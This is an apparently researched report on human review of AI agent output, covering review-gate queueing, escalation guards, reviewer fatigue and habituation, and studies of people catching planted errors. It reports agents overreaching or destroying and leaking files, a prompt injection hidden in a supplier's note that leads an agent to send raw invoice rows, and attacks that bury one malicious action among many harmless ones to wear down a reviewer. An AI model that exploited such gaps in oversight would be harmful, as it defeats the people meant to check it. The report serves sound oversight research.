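Since February 2026, X has also had Collaborative Notes, in which a model drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model rewrites it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions written in the first three months. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes were shown publicly, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone.

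One reason seems to be that each revision is a new note and has to collect ratings again. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Collaborative notes also tend to be on posts that no one else has written a note for, which may be harder cases. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward. The problem is milder with one reviewer, but whenever an agent revises a message in the side discussion, the officer still has to read it again before promoting it.

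#### The AI share of the record

Within a year, AI accounts were writing a large share of the notes. In November 2025, CJR reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. Over the seven months R Street Institute studied, AI accounts wrote 13.9% of the notes shown. Indicator, a news site, reported that eight accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, according to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown.

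People still approve every note, but they can only approve what someone has proposed. Of the posts with a shown note that June, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. If the AI writers overlook a topic and no volunteer takes it up, the raters have nothing to promote on that topic. Likewise, the officer has nothing to promote about the cost of chargers if none of the three agents mentions it.

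### The case for open channels

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) advises teams to work in public within the company, because an agent knows only what it can read: "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." Anthropic draws a few security boundaries around whole workspaces and lets both people and agents read everything inside each one, instead of deciding channel by channel what agents may see. For example, an agent that can read the decisions from a meeting won't propose a project that the team has just dropped.

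Jaime DeLanghe, the chief product officer of Slack, makes the same case in Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*. The article recommends making channels public by default and private only for a specific reason, because agents that report on the work can't see private channels. Both articles make an exception for sensitive matters.

Both companies describe their own practice and don't compare it with teams that restrict what agents read, and both sell products that work better when agents can read more. The basic point is still sound, because a drafter that never sees the side discussion may write a page about hydrogen buses after the critic has ruled them out.

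The two approaches conflict less if a team separates what agents may read from what they may rely on. The side discussion can stay open to everyone while the report contains only promoted text. Community Notes works roughly this way, since contributors can read drafts that the public can't. But unapproved text can still reach the public. In October 2025, an AI account drafted a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The note was wrong and raters never approved it, but according to CJR, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them.

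Agents may be even worse than people at keeping drafts and approved text apart, because both appear as text in the same context. The outdated notice in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, described earlier, spread this way. Labeling unchecked messages might help, but only if each agent takes the label into account. It is probably safer to leave the side discussion out of the agents' normal context and let them search it when they have a question, such as why the team dropped hydrogen.

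Whether to restrict what reaches the drafter depends on how much harm an error does compared with a missing piece of context. Suppose a side discussion has 100 messages, of which 30 would help the drafter and 10 are wrong. The officer promotes 12 of the helpful messages and one of the wrong ones. Compared with an open channel, the drafter loses 18 helpful messages and avoids nine errors. Even before counting the officer's time, promotion is better only if an average error does more than twice as much harm as an average helpful message does good. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies here measured both the harm avoided and the help lost.

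The harm from promoting an error, compared with the harm from leaving something out, must vary a lot with the kind of message. A wrong cost figure can ruin the whole report, so figures should need the officer's approval. The reasons behind a decision do little harm if they are slightly wrong, and agents repeat old work without them, so the team can let agents promote those without approval. When the officer refuses to promote something, the shared record should also include a one-line note, such as "hydrogen buses: ruled out, no local fuel supply". The drafter then learns the decision without having to read the forty messages that led to it.

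## How much traffic a human gate can carry

A reviewer has to read about as fast as the agents write, or the conversation slows down. In their study of AGDebugger, Epperson and colleagues counted 6,368 words in the log of the 71-message run and 7,230 in the log of the 90-message run. At 238 words a minute, a typical speed for adults reading English non-fiction, the logs take about 27 and 30 minutes to read.

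Reading each message once, without checking it, takes 20 to 23 seconds. Some messages, such as the output of a Python script, are harder to read than prose. An officer who opens the bus trial to check one figure could spend several minutes on a thirty-word message.

The evidence on how many messages a reviewer can handle comes from queueing theory, simulations and studies of people checking agents' work, not from studies of people gating live dialogue between agents.

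### A queue at the gate

Suppose one officer reviews the messages of several agent teams. On average 1.5 messages arrive per minute, at random moments, and a review takes 30 seconds. Let λ be the number of messages that arrive per minute and μ the number the officer can review per minute. The officer is busy for a share λ/μ of the time, here 1.5/2, or 75%. The average time from a message's arrival to the decision is

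W = 1/(μ − λ) = 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2 minutes

The message waits a minute and a half for a half-minute review, even though the officer is idle a quarter of the time. Messages wait because they sometimes arrive in bunches, and the officer can't use earlier idle time to review them.

| Messages per minute | Share of time the officer is busy | Average time at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 minute |
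| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 2 or more | 100% | The queue grows without limit |

The formula assumes that some reviews take much longer than others. At 1.5 messages a minute, the average time at the gate is also two minutes if nine reviews in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes two minutes because the officer looks something up. If the tenth takes three minutes, the average rises to about eight minutes. If it takes four, the officer never catches up. A reviewer who easily keeps pace with ordinary messages can therefore fall behind because of a modest amount of real checking, which is what catches errors like the one about operating costs.

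In a single group chat, the orchestrator can prevent a queue by holding back the next agent until the officer has decided on the last message. If an agent writes for 10 seconds and the officer reviews for 30, the thread advances by one message every 40 seconds, and a 71-message run takes 47 minutes instead of the 12 it would take without review. Doubling the agents' writing speed would save only six minutes, because review takes up most of the time.

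A second reviewer who shared the queue would cut the average time at the gate from two minutes to about 35 seconds. But to tell whether a new message contradicts an earlier one, each reviewer would have to read what the other had admitted, which would use up much of the time saved.

Better tools may let one person supervise slightly more agents. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people supervising several coding agents, participants using a monitoring tool ran 3.25 agents in parallel, about one more than without it. They also finished more work in less time. Their ratings of whether their interventions had redirected an agent did not change significantly, so the study is stronger evidence that the tool helps people run more agents than that it helps them correct agents.

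Developers can also keep jobs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A person needs less than four minutes to read ten messages of the length that Epperson and colleagues recorded.

### Letting a program decide first

If a program reads each message first, the officer needs to see only the doubtful ones. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing*, describe a check of this kind for advice on machining titanium rotor blades. A critic agent accepts each recommendation, sends it back for revision, or escalates it to a person. It checks four things:

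- whether the answer addresses the question
- whether every number comes from the output of a calculation tool
- whether every stated constraint cites evidence that an agent retrieved
- whether the proposed change is physically plausible and within safety limits

A high overall score can't make up for a failed check. After a fixed number of attempts, the critic escalates to a person, who gets the recommendation, a list of the failed checks, and the minimum extra information needed to decide. This is probably quicker to deal with than a message alone. CAMEL's AI critic instead picks an option at random when it runs out of retries.

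In this system, a person also reviews the accepted recommendations before anyone uses them. A dialogue gate would save time only if it let accepted messages through unread. The 40% figure is in the trial and the message cites it, so the claim about operating costs might well get through, like a misread amount in the invoice workflow described earlier.

Another method is to sort messages by risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, suggest that an automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, have a high impact, reach outside the organisation, or are new or uncertain. Dialogue is harder to sort this way than actions, because the harm a message does depends on how other agents use it. For example, the policy might let through a passing remark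 that contains a cost figure, and a drafting agent might then base a summary on that figure, which no person has reviewed.

Someone or something also has to start the escalation. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways: a rule that the developer wrote in advance, a request from an uncertain agent, or an orchestrator that notices unusual behaviour or rising costs. Requests from agents wouldn't catch the error in the bus figure, because the researcher misread the table without any sign of doubt and so had no reason to ask.

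The share of cases that people must review depends heavily on how often their reviews succeed. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates this share for business agents with a target reliability of 76%. When the assumed success rate of human review falls from 90% to 80%, the average share rises by 23 percentage points, to 76.3% of all cases.

A simplified example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose an agent alone is right in 60% of cases and the target is 76%. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the share of cases they must handle, q, is given by 0.6(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.76, so q is about 53%. If they are right 80% of the time, q rises to 80%. The less accurate reviewers therefore handle about 50% more cases, and the extra work could make them even less accurate.

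An agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many cases a human will have to review. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems with accuracies only 0.3 points apart needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same target. The one that needed less review was presumably better at identifying its own doubtful answers.

### Reading a summary of the run

The officer could also let the agents work and then check a shorter account of what they did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several such accounts in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web for a user and lists its steps in a record called a trace. They judged the results of web tasks, so the studies show how well people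 find errors in a trace, not how well they gate messages.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could see the full trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and they still didn't get the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some only skimmed it.

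The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But the participants' explanations fit the ranking, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the bus research would also look reasonable, because it would accurately show that the researcher opened the trial and read the cost table.

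For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and compared this screen with the plain trace.

| Measure | Plain trace | Trace with linked list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to judge an answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the participant spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

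The difference in accuracy could easily be chance in a study of this size. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again. One possible cause is the green tick beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met. The researchers prepared these checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the trace wrongly stated that it had been met.

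A summary of this kind therefore leaves out the mistakes that the agent doesn't know it has made. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight only works if the person can "independently see into the loop". For the bus report, the officer would need a link to the trial's table as well as the researcher's description of it. The list of assumptions still seems worth having, because an entry such as "Assumed that the 40% applies to all operating costs" would give the officer something specific to check, if the researcher recognised it as an assumption.

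### Asking the reviewer fewer questions

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split the judgement of a document between a model, which scores every aspect, and a person, who scores only the few aspects where a human view adds most. They tested how well this predicted the average score that human reviewers had given each of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The test used ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of the claims.

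Let H_j be the person's score on aspect j. Subtract whatever the model's scores already predict about it, and call the remainder R_j. In the simplest version of the rule, the value of asking a person about aspect j is

value(j) = β_j² × Var(R_j)

Here β_j measures how strongly the remainder predicts the final score, and Var(R_j) measures how much the remainder varies between papers. If the model rates every paper's clarity two points too high, a program can subtract two points without human input. But only a person can tell papers apart on rigour when the model gives nearly all of them the same mark and human marks range widely.

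With GPT-5-mini as the model and human scores on three aspects, the prediction was off by an average of 0.475 points on the ten-point scale. The average error was 0.481 with human scores on all ten aspects and about 0.70 with the model's scores alone. The rule chose claims and evidence, originality, and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist of those three aspects would have worked just as well. Asking instead about the aspects on which the model and the person seemed most likely to disagree gave clearly worse predictions.

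Tan and colleagues used a model to extract the ten scores from full reviews that people had already written, so no reviewer in the study answered only three questions. They expect their results to be somewhat optimistic for that reason. They also make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer still has to read the whole paper. The officer likewise has to read a message before judging whether its figure matches the source, but could let a program check style and structure.

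The person never examines the aspects that the rule leaves to the model. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the rule never selected it for human judgment. Tan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide in advance which aspects people must always judge, however rarely they matter. Always having a person judge ethics added one question and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points. The council might do the same for passenger safety, which could be the most important point in a message even if almost no other message mentions it.

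### Batches, samples and limits

Two participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted the system to collect its questions and ask them in a single interruption. If a reviewer spends 10 of the 30 seconds per review remembering what the conversation was about, reviewing six messages together takes 130 seconds instead of 180. But at 1.5 messages a minute, the gate must hold the first message for more than three minutes until the sixth arrives.

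Reviewing messages in batches suits agents that work independently. In a group chat where each agent replies to the last message, a batch can build up only if the agents read one another's messages before the officer reviews them. The officer then sees an error only after other agents have used it.

With sampling, the officer reviews a random selection of messages and the program admits the rest. This gives weak protection to any single conversation. If 4 of 71 messages are wrong and the officer reads 7 at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 35%. Sampling is more useful for estimating how often errors occur, but this takes more messages than people might expect. After 30 sampled messages with no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. Tan and colleagues recommend fully reviewing a random fraction of cases to estimate how many errors selective review misses.

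Reid and colleagues propose limiting how much each reviewer handles in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk, but they don't suggest any numbers. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or bring in more reviewers. A limit on the number of messages would count a one-line reply the same as a 200-page appendix. If the developer lets the program pass messages over the limit without review, the reviewer never sees the last messages of a busy day.

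To tell when a reviewer is overloaded, Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item and the share of decisions the reviewer overrides. None of these directly measures whether the reviewer catches errors. A short queue could mean that the reviewer is efficient or has stopped reading. They therefore also recommend inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. This tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to insert, and if the reviewer approves a planted error at a dialogue gate, the program has to remove it before the agents read it.

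### A reviewer who tires

In the queue model, the officer's hundredth review is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption and asks how many actions a program should escalate to a person whose attention declines. The paper covers coding agents' actions, such as deleting files or publishing code, and combines measurements of an automatic guard with a simulated reviewer.

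The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below a threshold and escalates the others. Turan tested it on 125 actions, most chosen to be difficult. Turan personally labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Some safe actions looked alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded code packages, and some dangerous ones were disguised, such as a delete command in encoded text.

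#### The guard and the labels

To let no dangerous action through in these cases, the guard had to escalate practically every safe one as well. Turan also set a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that the guard should have blocked and 1 for a false alarm. With those penalties, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Using a stronger scoring model, Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Haiku, helped only slightly.

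The right labels were also open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one, and one strict about rules. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. One model playing three roles is a weak substitute for three people, but real reviewers probably differ in their tolerance for risk too. An officer and a colleague who share a queue might therefore apply different standards to the same agents.

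#### The tiring reviewer

The cost calculation assumes that the person gets every escalated case right. Turan's other calculation replaces that person with one whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In the formula, which does not account for rest, C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the share caught falls to half by the 50th review and is one in five from the 65th onwards.

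The simulation varied the guard's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
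| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in all three rows because each review past the reviewer's capacity lowers the reliability of later ones by two percentage points. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, one extra review reduces the number the reviewer can expect to catch by 0.2. If the reviewer's reliability is now 50%, that review is worthwhile only if the action under review has more than a 40% chance of being dangerous.

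This result depends on the guard's ability to pick out the harmless actions. In the model, the reviewer's reliability never falls below 20%, so even a tired reviewer has some chance of catching an error with each extra review. If a program skipped messages at random, more reviews would therefore always catch more errors. For a 71-message run with errors scattered at random and C = 25, the formula gives a catch rate of 70% if the officer reads everything and 49% if the officer reads a random 36 messages. Tiredness is therefore a reason to review less only if the council also has an automatic check that can tell harmless messages from risky ones better than chance.

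An attacker could exploit the tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If C is 25 and the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success, and adding more raises the chance to a ceiling of about 80%. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless ones. Its chance of success then rises, reaching the same ceiling by about 250. In an agent conversation, a critic agent that sends many messages could have the same effect by accident.

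Turan states that the reviewer's decline in reliability is an assumption, and that the best escalation rate is below 100% because of it. The figures of 64% and 72% are therefore not targets for a real gate. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, so a real one would miss more at the start. The next section covers other researchers' measurements of how scrutiny falls with repetition.

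### When more intervention makes things worse

A person who steps in more often can also disrupt work that was going well. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 397 tasks in six areas, including customer service, coding and research planning. A language model, GPT-4.1, played the human and could answer the agents' questions, comment on their output, and approve or refuse their actions. It was taking part in the work rather than making decisions at a gate, although commenting on output is close to sending a message back for revision.

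When the agent and the simulated human worked back and forth in an "equal partnership", the five models tested had success rates that averaged 8.4 percentage points higher than when they worked alone. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't use the help. All five models are old, so their success rates don't show what current agents can do.

The researchers then gave the simulated human a more active role in the coding and research tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent too. The human provided a prepared piece of relevant information at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had asked for it.

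| | Coding (115 tasks) | Research (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with no human | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Solved under equal partnership | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Solved with the more active human | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| Failed under equal partnership, solved with the more active human | 19 tasks | 8 tasks |
| Solved under equal partnership, failed with the more active human | 6 tasks | 7 tasks |

The more active human rescued 27 tasks but caused 13 new failures. A model that reviewed these failures classified seven as caused by information that came too early and six as caused by redundant or distracting information. It attributed none to misleading information or to the agent's misuse of information. Six of the seven premature interventions were in research tasks, where the human may have narrowed the work before the agents had explored the options. An officer could do the same by telling the researcher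 about the council's charger contract before the researcher had finished comparing the buses.

This evidence is only suggestive. Each task ran once per setting, and some tasks would probably switch between success and failure if rerun unchanged. In research, the split of eight to seven is about what chance would produce. The more active human also followed a script, whereas a real officer could wait for a better moment.

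Wu and colleagues also tested each of the three kinds of participation on its own. On 35 tasks that involved actions needing permission, the agents avoided unauthorised actions in every task when the human could only approve or refuse actions, in 54% of tasks when the human could only comment on output, and in 97% when all three kinds were available. In five of the six types of task, the best single kind did better than all three together, though some of the differences were small. An officer with little time may therefore lose little by doing only one job at the gate, such as checking figures.

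The agents were not good at deciding when to ask for permission. On coding tasks under equal partnership, a judge model gave their requests an average score of 0.15, where 0 is a needless question about a trivial step and 1 is a well-justified request. If a gate escalates every request, much of the reviewer's attention could go to needless questions.

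## How accurately people judge agent output, and how that changes with repetition

A reviewer at a gate can admit a harmful message, which is a miss, or block a good one, which is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of harmful messages the reviewer blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of good messages the reviewer blocks.

Suppose the council's agents write 1,000 messages, and 10 of them are harmful in the way the misread bus figure was. The officer blocks 80% of the harmful messages and 5% of the rest.

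| | Harmful | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | about 50 | about 58 |
| Admitted | 2 | about 940 | about 942 |

Only about one blocked message in seven was harmful, because good messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of blocked messages that deserved it is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

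If 100 of the 1,000 messages were harmful, the same officer would be right in 64% of blocks. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when harmful messages are rare. When only 10 are harmful, the officer makes the right decision on about 948 messages, while someone who let every message through would be right on 990. The officer's blocks are still worthwhile if a harmful message does more than about six times as much damage as a needless block.

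Psychologists separate how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart from how cautious they are. A common measure of the first is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell the two kinds apart, and the officer's is about 2.5. If the officer gets tired of needless blocks and cuts the false alarm rate to 1% with no change in d′, the hit rate drops to 56%. More than four harmful messages then get through instead of two, although the officer is as skilled as before.

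### What the reviewer can see

Some approvals fail because the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents, mostly coding agents, that destroyed or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Six cases had both problems.

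Those 80 cases don't measure how well people judge, because nobody judged anything in them. The 31 uninformative approvals are a different failure, since even a careful person could have said yes. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. In another example from the reports, the coding agent Codex asked a user to approve a dense one-line script for replacing a word in a file, and offered to stop asking about that kind of command.

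The reports can't show how often approvals fail, because people rarely publicly report an approval that went well. A message gate has an advantage over these prompts because the officer can read the whole message, though the officer can't know what the drafter will do with it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people judge an agent's requests when the screen shows more. Each of 80 volunteers approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to get only summary totals, but an instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine by itself because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

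Each volunteer used one of four screens. The d′ values here follow from the pooled rates.

| Screen | Unsafe requests stopped | Good requests blocked | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
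| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

With more information, people became more cautious and better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The last screen added a sentence stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but no new facts. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with this screen than with the plain log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the difference could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both this screen and the plain log.

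In real use, far fewer than half of the requests would be harmful. If 10 in 1,000 were harmful and the volunteers' rates held, people using the best screen would block about eight of them along with 140 good requests. People using the barest screen would block four or five, along with about 83 good ones. With either screen, only about one in twenty blocked requests would be harmful. People would probably also catch a smaller share of the harmful requests, since they would see them rarely and have less reason to expect them.

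These volunteers judged actions, but the results support the earlier suggestion that the officer needs the trial's table as well as the researcher's description of it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found broadly similar rates among people without a software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

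Some of the misses are debatable. Of those 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many of the 30 may have thought the call was a good idea. A council that wants to count misses at its gate also has to decide first what counts as harmful.

Writing rules in advance didn't help. Another group in Yan's study first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group with no rules. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later and the two groups didn't see exactly the same requests.

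### Errors planted in finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people who knew basic Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect that the researchers had planted. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

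Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Step | Attempts that got this far |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the required check | 65 of 71 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| That produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
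| Participant fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps.)

The biggest loss came from checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but it ignored them. Some people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, which wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, the officer at the council's gate has to look at the row heading in the trial, because rereading the researcher's sentence and asking "Are you sure?" would be a weak check.

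Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the council should probably favor knowledge of buses over knowledge of chatbots when choosing a reviewer.

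Detection also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% for one task to 75% for another, so a gate doesn't have a single detection rate. For example, an officer might catch most wrong dates but few misread tables.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions they see before judging for themselves. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

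At a gate, the officer always sees the agent's version first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends, among other remedies, that people record their own view before they see the agent's. The officer can't do that for every message, but could look up the trial's main cost figure before opening the researcher's summary.

#### Clinicians checking written drafts

Clinicians who review AI-drafted replies to patients do a job much like gating dialogue, since they read a short text and decide whether another person should get it, and in what form. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a simulation in which the replies clinicians wrote by themselves differed significantly in content from both the model's drafts and the replies written with a draft's help. The researchers took this as early evidence that clinicians anchor on the draft. When the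 model was wrong, it had usually misjudged the situation or its urgency but got the medical facts right, so a reviewer who checks only facts would miss that kind of error. The simulation didn't plant errors, so it can't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

Clinicians don't seem to approve the drafts without checking them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians seldom used the drafts in live pilots, and that the drafts nearly always needed editing before being sent. Some of that editing may have been for length or tone, since the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies.

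Results from two other medical settings are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. In the randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of a model's responses, though they may have missed some. Cardiologists who oversaw the model mostly identified the hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall.

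Reviewers in both settings often had something to compare the text with. A clinician reading a consultation note was usually at the consultation, and a cardiologist has the patient's test results. Peer reviewers have little beyond the paper, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Having something to check the text against may explain much of the gap between good and bad results. If so, an officer with the bus trial open would probably judge agent output more accurately than one who reads only the thread.

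According to *For the record*, omissions are hard to catch even when reviewers have the source, because they have to notice what is missing.

### What changes after many approvals

Scrutiny can fade quickly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The group with the gap had only six people, so the result is only suggestive. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue, a similar decline over longer periods, as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

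The most detailed field evidence of habituation comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. The 11,429 reviews date from about seven months of 2025. Approval rates are low partly because reviewers can also ask for corrections or just comment.

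| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Corrections requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and last tenths of reviews, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The two results are compatible, because averaging the first five tenths and the last five gives a gap of 7.4 points. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change.

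#### Habituation or justified trust?

Reviewers may have approved more because the code improved, or because they had learned that it was better than they had feared. Yu and colleagues made several comparisons to test these explanations.

The first comparison was with code written by people in the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. Reviewers therefore hadn't just become more lenient about all code. But the same pattern would appear if agents had improved and people hadn't, so it isn't evidence that reviewers' increased trust in agents was unjustified.

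The size of the changes stayed about the same, so the agents' later work can't have been easier to approve because it was shorter, though it may have been better.

The comparison of experience with calendar time is stronger evidence that the reviewers changed. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the date added almost nothing. If better agents explained the rise, approval should have followed the date for everyone. People who reviewed more than one agent also became more lenient towards three of them by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which again suggests a change in the reviewers. Approval fell for a fourth agent, Cursor, but that result comes from only ten reviewers. However, a person's experience and the date always increase together, so ten or twenty reviews per person are a weak basis for separating them. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs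 to give an agent, and so seen better code as they gained experience.

Yu and colleagues rely mostly on the reviewers' comments. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. That seems too strong, because comments are a poor measure of inspection when the code is good and even a careful reader has little to comment on.

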